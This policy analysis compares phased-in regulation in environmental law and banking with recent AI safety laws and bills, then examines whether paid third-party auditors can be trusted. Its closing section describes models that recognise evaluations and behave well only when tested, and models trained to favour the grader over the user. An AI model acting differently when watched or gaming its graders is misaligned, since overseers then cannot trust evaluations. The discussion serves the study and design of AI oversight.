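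Asbestos was the strongest candidate for a ban, since doctors had known for decades that it caused lung disease and cancer. After ten years of work, the EPA issued a rule in 1989 that would have ended almost all remaining uses in three stages by 1996. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk, and the court ruled that it had not properly compared a ban with milder measures. The judges also objected to the cost, remarking that the bans on asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings would cost about $250 million and save less than half as many people over 13 years as swallowed toothpicks could be expected to kill.

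The EPA restricted no other existing chemical under the same power before 2016, when Congress rewrote the law and added deadlines for reviews. For four decades, manufacturers could keep selling existing chemicals as long as the agency did nothing. They had little reason to study their own products, because bad results were among the few things that could lead to a restriction.

### Bank rules on a timetable

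Basel III is a set of standards that central banks and bank supervisors negotiated after the 2008 financial crisis. One of them, the liquidity coverage ratio, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If a bank could lose $100 billion in such a month, a 60% requirement means it must hold $60 billion in those assets, and a 100% requirement means the full $100 billion.

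In 2010 the Basel Committee, which writes the standards, planned to start at 100% in January 2015. In 2013 it agreed to start at 60% instead and add ten percentage points every January to reach 100% in 2019. It also let banks count more kinds of assets and assumed smaller withdrawals. These changes weakened the standard, but the new timetable held. The United States required its largest banks to reach 100% by January 2017 and the EU required it by January 2018, both ahead of schedule. By 2019 large international banks averaged over 130%.

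Luckily for the banks, central banks were buying huge quantities of bonds to support their economies, which left commercial banks with large reserves that counted towards the requirement. Regulators might not have kept to the schedule if liquid assets had been scarce.

Other parts of Basel III had dates too, but governments kept moving them. A rule on stable funding over a full year was due to start in 2018 but didn't reach American and European banks until mid-2021. The committee's last major package, finished in 2017, limits how far large banks can use their own risk models to reduce their capital requirements, among other changes. It was due to start in January 2022, but the committee postponed it by a year during the pandemic. The EU introduced most of it in January 2025 but postponed the part on trading risks to 2026 and then to 2027. Britain moved its start to January 2027. American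 regulators proposed a version in July 2023 that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks campaigned fiercely against it, and the regulators had still not adopted a final rule at the end of 2025.

European and British officials justified their delays partly by pointing to the American one. Each government feared that its banks would lose business if it went first.

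Regulators can also weaken a rule after it is fully phased in. In 2019 American regulators removed the liquidity requirement for some banks with less than $250 billion in assets, including Silicon Valley Bank. In March 2023 the bank's customers withdrew $42 billion in one day and it failed. The Federal Reserve's own review estimated that in February 2023 the bank held about 17% less in liquid assets than the earlier rules would have required.

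### Four features that separate the cases

| | Date fixed in law | Automatic step-up | Penalty for missing it | Who gained from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean Air Act exemption** | None | None | Fines and new controls, but only after proof of a modification | Owners of old plants |
| **1976 chemicals law** | None for old chemicals | None | None until the EPA finished a rule | Makers of old chemicals |
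| **Basel III liquidity rule** | Yes | Ten points each January | Supervisors could demand a plan to restore the ratio | Banks short of liquid assets |
| **Basel III's last package** | Yes, but governments moved it | Planned, but moved with the start date | None for banks until their country adopted the rule | Banks that relied on their own models |

The last Basel package also had a date, so a date alone was not enough. The liquidity rule had an advantage because American and European regulators wrote its rising percentages into binding rules before the first date arrived. After that, a bank's requirement rose every year unless somebody changed the law. The last package was delayed before many governments had adopted binding rules, so banks benefited when officials did nothing. Inaction also favoured the owners of old power plants and the makers of old chemicals. REACH, the EU's later chemicals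 law, reversed this by taking an unregistered chemical off the market once its registration deadline passed.

Four cases can't establish which feature matters most. The liquidity rule also cost most banks less than higher capital requirements would have, and companies fight harder over expensive duties. But the pattern does suggest checking what would happen to any exemption or delay if legislators, regulators and courts all failed to act. If it would continue, its beneficiaries only have to prevent a decision, which is much easier than winning one.

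Congress designed a 1984 hazardous waste law around this problem. The law told the EPA to set treatment standards in stages, and barred companies from putting a waste in landfill if the agency missed the final deadline in May 1990. This gave industry as much reason as environmentalists to want the standards finished. The EPA issued the last set on the day they were due, although it gave companies extra time where there was too little capacity to treat a waste.

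### What carries over to AI

An exemption that covers only AI models already on sale would usually stop mattering on its own, as it did for cars, because developers replace models quickly. A delay that also covers new models is the greater danger for AI, because a new frontier model is usually more capable than the last and can therefore do more damage, whereas new cars were cleaner than the ones they replaced.

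Suppose a developer releases a model every six months. The current model is expected to cause 10 units of harm before it is replaced, and each successor causes 50% more than the model before it. Exempting the current model from testing leaves those 10 units unaddressed. A two-year delay for all new models exempts the next four releases, which cause 15, 22.5, about 34 and about 51 units, or roughly 122 in total. Testing wouldn't prevent all of that harm, but the delay gives up about twelve times as much potential protection as the exemption. For a coal plant built to last 30 years, a two-year delay would cover a fifteenth of its life.

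A **fixed end date** would also work well for AI if the law measures the delay in months. The end of an exemption should not depend on an event that the developer controls. The EU's exemption for high-risk AI systems already on sale ends when their design changes significantly, a test similar to the Clean Air Act's. A company could keep the exemption by splitting a large upgrade into small ones, as utilities did with boilers, or by putting off a safety improvement that might count as a significant change. A final date for every system would limit both problems, however the courts defined a significant change.

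An **automatic step-up** is harder to copy, because the Basel schedule relied on a ratio that supervisors could calculate, and there is no such ratio for alignment. A law could instead add duties over time. For example, it could require a developer to report incidents and test for biological and hacking risks from the first day, add tests for deception after three months, and require outside evaluators to repeat all the tests after six months. It could also bring the last step forward for any model that exceeds a set level of dangerous capability, so that developers couldn't release a much more capable model under rules meant for weaker ones.

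The penalty must not depend on a long investigation. Utilities could argue for 20 years about what counted as maintenance while their plants kept running. A rule barring the sale of a new frontier model until a regulator has judged its tests adequate would work more like REACH. If official standards were late, developers could use a stricter temporary method already named in the law. They would then want the regulator to finish the permanent standards, much as industry did with hazardous waste.

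**Who gains from delay** is the hardest feature to change. A legislature can always amend its own law, as the EU did when it postponed the fixed dates it had set for its rules on high-risk AI. Lawmakers can still make postponement less attractive. They could give developers that finish their evaluations early a benefit that ends if the deadline moves, such as priority for government contracts. Those developers would lose from a delay and may lobby against it. Lawmakers could also limit any single postponement to three months and keep the earlier steps in force throughout. A company that wanted a two-year delay would then have to win eight separate votes, with more capable models coming out between them.

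## What AI developers have accepted so far, and at what price

Lawmakers have been bargaining over AI safety law since 2024, and their successive drafts show which duties disappeared while companies were lobbying and which ones companies came to support. The law is too new to show whether its concessions will end.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, was the first major American attempt to regulate frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and required them to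 be able to shut down any model they still controlled. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to vet customers who wanted enough to train such a model.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support a narrower bill, and in August Wiener met many of its requests. He dropped plans for a new state agency. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency would have overseen the law instead. He also limited fines to cases where a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent a disaster, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

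Wiener's concessions won lukewarm support from Anthropic, which wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also backed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

The legislature passed the bill anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones can be dangerous too (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most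 basic functions of a large system.

The first objection can't be the whole explanation, because a year later Newsom signed a law that also covers only the largest models. The second objection fits that decision better, since the new law set no safety standard for models to meet. Lobbying by developers may have influenced him, but prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also opposed the earlier bill.

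### What California settled for

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers, and a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

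SB 53 left out the vetoed bill's ban on unreasonably risky releases, its shutdown duty and its checks on buyers of computing power. One version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote. The experts Newsom consulted after the veto favoured more outside assessment, so their report doesn't account for the removal.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and asked the governor to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California granted a small part of this by allowing developers to follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports if the state approves one.

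Agreeing to SB 53 required little change from the leading developers, because they already published safety frameworks voluntarily. But the law lets the state fine a company for breaking promises that it could previously drop when they became inconvenient. The law's weakness is that each company writes its own promises and can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to pass amendments in the new year.

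The amendments replaced much of the Act with California's wording. They removed the ban on risky deployment and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. An audit requirement had already been dropped, "quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must keep the state informed about who owns them. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write more rules, so New York can tighten the requirements without passing another law.

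OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version of the Act, though each said it wanted a national standard. Meanwhile Leading the Future, a campaign network that OpenAI's president gave money to, chose the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as the first politician it would try to defeat. A company's public statement therefore doesn't fully show what its leaders are doing about a bill.

Hochul also had her own reasons to follow California. Matching laws are cheaper to obey and easier to defend. A few days before she signed, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered burdensome.

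### How Illinois got outside audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit, a duty that California and New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says this goes "a significant step further" than the other two laws. The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

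The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill as it went through the legislature. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. NYU Stern says the rest of the technology industry lobbied fiercely against it.

The companies received less in return than they had once sought. OpenAI had already dropped its request for a liability shield in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists one concession that became law, a ban on AI regulation by cities and counties. Developers also got time, since the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits don't begin until January 2028, 18 months after Pritzker signed it. A developer that releases a new model every six months will have released three before the audits begin.

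The audits also check only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. If a company promises to run one weak test for biological risk and runs it, it passes. A law that required auditors to judge whether the test was adequate would cost developers more and give them less control over the result, so their support for SB 315 doesn't show that they would accept such a law.

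Lawyers disagree about how much the three laws simplify a developer's work. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes them as essentially a national framework. The definitions mostly match, so a developer can use one framework in all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, so it is hard for a large company to avoid them.

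A Massachusetts Senate proposal for more frequent checks has divided the companies that agreed on Illinois. It would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that the proposal put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI.

### The European code that Meta refused

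In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were already law when companies had to decide what to sign. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most capable models and calls for a safety framework, outside evaluation in most cases, and reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

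A company that signs the code gets leniency from the Commission in the first year and a clearer way to prove that it is obeying the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed, though Google warned that the code could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Its refusal therefore hurt Europe much less than a refusal to support SB 1047 hurt California, where opponents could still stop the duties from becoming law.

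xAI signed the safety and security chapter but not the other two, and objected particularly to the code's approach to copyright. The copyright chapter deals with the data companies use for training, where a concession could expose a developer to expensive claims from publishers and artists. The safety duties were evidently easier to accept. Lawmakers who put both in one package may lose a company's support for the safety rules because of an unrelated dispute, and the code's separate chapters avoided that.

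The experts who drafted the code also made trade-offs. In the March 2025 version, they moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to an optional list. The four risks developers still had to assess were weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) have proposed bringing much of the state system into federal law. They released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and introduced a revised bill, H.R. 9925, in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later training by the same developer counts towards the total, so the bill avoids the gap in the European Commission's definition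 of a new model.

The duties grow with a company's size, measured over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
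| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

A company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would have only the lightest duties, even if it used the model every day for its own research.

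A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license verifiers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods for approval. Once hired, a verifier can see unredacted records and must report at least every six months. The developer and the Under Secretary receive each report at the same time, so the developer can't soften bad findings before officials see them.

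If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The verifier then has a week to judge whether the developer's response is enough. The bill would fine a developer that doesn't answer, but it has no clear penalty for one that answers, disagrees and doesn't make the corrections. The Under Secretary may be able to close that gap, since the bill calls for rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

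The bill also defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster intolerable. This definition allows a more useful model to carry more risk and gives developers a reason to estimate benefits generously.

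**Incidents and penalties.** The bill would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Losing control of a model counts even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, although the bill doesn't define loss of control. Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. A company that was a year late with its annual audit could owe $365 million, probably far more than the audit would cost.

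**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk must be a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The Secretary must normally give the developer a chance to fix the problem first, but can act without warning if the danger is too close to allow this. The first order can last 45 days, during which a court can intervene only on constitutional grounds, though the developer can get a hearing at the Commerce Department. Later orders last 90 days each, and the developer can challenge them in court.

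Under the bill, breaking an emergency order could lead to a fine of $10 million a day. In the earlier example of a new model that earned an extra $10 million a day, that fine would only cancel the gain. Individuals who wilfully break an order could also face up to ten years in prison, which is harder to treat as a business expense.

Developers would also gain some protection. Other federal officials, including the President, could stop a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. The bill doesn't shield developers from lawsuits over accidents, though it does shield the verifiers unless someone can prove wilful misconduct.

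**Preemption.** States could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this targets. The bill's wording is less clear, because a company and a state could disagree about whether an obligation that predates the federal law is "new". States would keep general laws, rules for protecting children and control over how their own agencies use AI. State attorneys general could also enforce much of the federal law.

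### What changed between June and July

The June draft would have preempted state law for only three years, after which the states would have recovered their powers automatically. The July bill's preemption has no end date, which makes the concession far more valuable to companies. States would get their powers back only if Congress voted to return them.

The sponsors narrowed preemption at the same time. The June version would have preempted any state law that specifically regulated the development of an AI model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July version preempts state laws on three subjects. The June version would probably have preempted a state law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, but such a law might survive the July version.

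Some duties became stricter. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and reportable incidents now include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The power to issue emergency orders also seems to be new, since the Forum's account of the June draft doesn't list it.

The July bill also reduced other duties. It requires only very large developers to have a licensed verifier, whereas the June draft required this of every large developer. It also drops the June draft's protections for employees who report violations. California's and Illinois's protections would probably remain, because whistleblowing is not among the three subjects closed to the states. The bill now counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves harm from a single incident, which could exclude a model that helps with hundreds of smaller attacks.

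Preemption was always likely to be part of a federal deal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which would have given companies preemption without any safety duties in exchange. The vote showed that companies would have to accept such duties to get preemption. The duties should at least begin at the same time as preemption, but under the July bill they don't.

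If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, preemption would start that day. The Under Secretary would have until late December to write the rules, and large developers would have until July 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary first licensing one that has room for clients. If that happened in July 2028, the deadline would be July 2029. On the sponsors' reading, the existing state duties would have ended two years earlier.

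The bill sets no deadline for the first licence. An official who is short of staff or opposed to the law could delay the verifiers indefinitely while the states remain unable to act. Unlike the 2016 chemicals law, the bill doesn't return power to the states when the federal agency falls behind.

The Under Secretary must review the size thresholds every two years but can only raise them. If better algorithms allowed a company to build a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

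### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing its own bill to a few congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026. A company spokesperson first defended it as a set of "sensible policies" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates objected, and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

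The draft and the FRONTIER Act would displace similar state laws and use similar definitions of catastrophe. They differ most on who can check a developer and who can stop it.

| Test for gutting | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom and what does it cover? | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on the largest developers | Catastrophic risks, with added provisions on containment failures and automated AI research |
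| How strict is the duty? | Officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks | Stronger security provisions, but officials can't define what counts as a safe model |
| Can outsiders check compliance? | Licensed verifiers for very large developers, other auditors for large ones | Evaluators who register with the government and certify themselves |
| Can the government enforce it? | The Commerce Department can suspend a model and defend the order later | The Commerce Department must first persuade a federal court |
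| Can officials tighten it later? | Yes for frameworks and verifiers, but size thresholds can only rise | No, only Congress can |

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains how hard it would be to block a model under the draft bill. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the government or to the evaluator who had examined the model, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk, so in Calvin's view the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law.

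Hashim credits the draft with improving on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. These are some of the duties that matter most for loss of control, and they would place some burden on Anthropic. But the draft would not let officials write standards for evaluators or update the law as models changed. Combined with preemption, this would mean that only new legislation from Congress could strengthen the rules.

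*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and disputes a response from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that legislators had asked to see Anthropic's existing policy ideas as a bill, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include. He also said the thresholds for blocking a model came from California law, and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

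Cimino said that Congress should preempt state safety laws only if it passes a very strong federal standard. But some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any bill that didn't also limit regulation. Cimino promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He made no similar promise about the court order. He argued that the power to halt a model could be abused, but that the standard for using it must not be so high that the government never does.

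Cimino compares the procedure to the emergency powers in workplace safety law. Mowshowitz replies that those powers deal with ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible. Even in workplace cases, a court can restrain a dangerous employer without notice. Mowshowitz adds that the government already acts before arguing its case, and without any proper procedure, as it did with Anthropic's model Fable 5. He would prefer a formal power to suspend a model, followed by a quick challenge in court.

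The Fable 5 dispute may explain much of the draft. Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that the executive branch has treated capriciously and that now wants to protect itself. Such a developer could sincerely support strict testing while fearing the officials who would have the power to punish it. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of that fear by requiring written reasons, setting time limits and stopping other officials from acting on their own.

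The leak is still valuable evidence because Anthropic didn't write the text for the public, and it asked for more protection in private than its reputation suggested. But an opening offer shows what a company wants, not the strictest terms it would accept. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei publicly backed government power to block models and opposed broad preemption. If the criticism caused that change, Anthropic was willing to accept much stricter terms than it had first proposed, and lawmakers would have conceded too much by adopting its draft in October.

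### The accord at the White House

The easiest agreement to get was a voluntary accord with no legal force, which leading developers signed at the White House in September 2026. An executive order in June had already set up a voluntary arrangement for some developers to show the government their models before release, so that officials could assess risks to national security and cybersecurity.

A company can sign a voluntary accord without knowing what it will cost, because it can stop complying if the cost becomes too high. Signing may even save money if it persuades legislators that a law is unnecessary. The rule's cost in the acceptance condition is therefore close to zero, and the company needs no concession to sign. So the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many companies would accept the same duties in law.

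The accord also fails the fourth part of the test for gutting, because no regulator can fine a company for breaking it and a company that withdraws risks only its reputation. That risk can matter to a developer with large business customers, but it deters least when a delay would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Voluntary promises can still make later laws easier to pass. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised President Biden that they would test models before release, involve outside experts and protect unreleased weights. SB 53 later required large developers to publish how they handled the same things. By then the leading companies could hardly argue that the work was impossible, since they had said they were already doing it.

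### Which duties survived

The state laws still require developers to describe their own safety work, but they no longer include the duties that let someone else decide whether a model was safe enough.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
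| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| No release if the risk is unreasonable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut down models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training compute | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million. The laws that passed allow up to $1 million for a single violation. However, SB 1047's fines would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, while the later laws can penalise a developer for a missing report before anything has gone wrong.

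Since 2025, AI safety laws and proposals have become stricter. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, Illinois added audits, and the FRONTIER Act would add licensed verifiers and a power to stop models. Developers have accepted some of these measures. But no American law yet requires them to hold back a model that an outsider considers too dangerous, the duty that would burden them most.

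Industry pressure is a plausible reason for that pattern, and the most direct evidence of it comes from New York. But a duty may disappear from a bill for other reasons. Legislators sometimes ask for more than they expect to get, so they have something to concede. Wiener might have lost the audits in SB 53 even without lobbying, because he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. Lobbying is also hard to trace, since companies can oppose a bill through a trade association while saying little themselves.

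The companies' growing support is just as hard to interpret, because several changes happened at about the same time and any of them could have moved a developer from opposition to support. By 2026 models were much more capable, and OpenAI gave that as its reason for backing rules it had once declined to endorse. State laws had made further regulation more likely, so developers had less to lose by accepting it. The duties were also milder than those in SB 1047.

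Audit requirements offer the closest thing to a natural experiment. New York's was dropped, while Illinois kept one that two leading developers supported. The comparison is imperfect because the Illinois law came later, under a different governor, and gave companies until 2028 to prepare. The Massachusetts proposal could be more informative, because its evaluators would examine the risks themselves every four months and the developers that agreed in Illinois disagree about it. If it passes in that form despite objections from Google and OpenAI, the case that a costly check needs every large developer's consent will be much weaker.

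## Can checking be trusted when companies choose and pay the checkers?

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic supported yearly audits by private firms, while Anthropic's leaked draft would have required officials to persuade a court before blocking a model. Developers evidently find private verifiers easier to accept than government inspectors. One likely reason is that a developer can usually choose, pay and replace its verifier. A verifier that needs the developer's business has a reason to overlook problems. Pollution control and finance offer evidence of how much damage this conflict of interest does.

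### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

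*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors often made up their numbers. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. For particles in chimney gases, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and they put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below it. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

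The researchers and the pollution board then ran a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the experiment changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
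- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at plants in the reformed one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

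The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

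Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, but they explain why each depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win customers despite the repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, an assigned auditor could take a bribe or skip the work. And too low a fee wouldn't cover a full audit. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment as official policy.

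### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against bonds rated highly by the few agencies it recognised. Other regulators later wrote those agencies' ratings into their rules for banks and insurers. Issuers then needed a rating whether or not investors trusted it.

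Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and chose which agencies would rate them. The market in some sectors "actually penalizes quality", according to a 2007 presentation to Moody's board quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*. Issuers gave the work to whichever agency required the least protection against losses for its top grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that it had given its top grade in 2006.

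More competition seems to have made credit ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also matched the market's view of risk less closely and predicted defaults less accurately.

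An earlier draft, Becker and Milbourn's *Reputation and competition* (2009), suggests a reason. Where new agencies can't easily enter, concern for reputation helps keep ratings honest, and competition can weaken that discipline. An agency with a secure share of the market has more future profit to lose from a bad reputation. But Fitch's growth only coincided with the decline in quality, so something else may have contributed. Limiting the number of agencies isn't enough, since the mortgage ratings failed even though three agencies had nearly the whole market.

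Payment by issuers also appears to matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

Congress came close to changing this system. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have assigned a rating agency to each new structured security. The final law replaced the plan with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

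A law that requires developers to hire AI verifiers would create similar guaranteed demand. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would license verifiers but let very large developers hire their own. If ten verifiers competed for five such clients, losing a client could put a verifier out of business, and every developer would know it. Reputation would also restrain verifiers less than it did rating agencies in finance. Investors eventually discover a bad rating when the borrower defaults and they lose money, but a bad AI assessment may go unnoticed for years because the accident it failed to predict is rare.

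### What a test of the finished model misses

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. That gives them little useful evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier studies with OpenAI in which this awareness changed how models behaved. The joint work also found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for.

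Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, an evaluator would see it misbehave about twice and estimate a rate of 0.2%. If the evaluator instead read the records of 1,000 real tasks that the model did for the developer's own staff, about 20 would show misbehaviour. The evaluator could also turn some of those tasks into new tests, which would be harder for the model to tell from real work.

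Training records show why the model behaves well. If the developer trained it on tasks very like the evaluator's tests, a good score proves little. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, similarly writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that when companies publish alignment results, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

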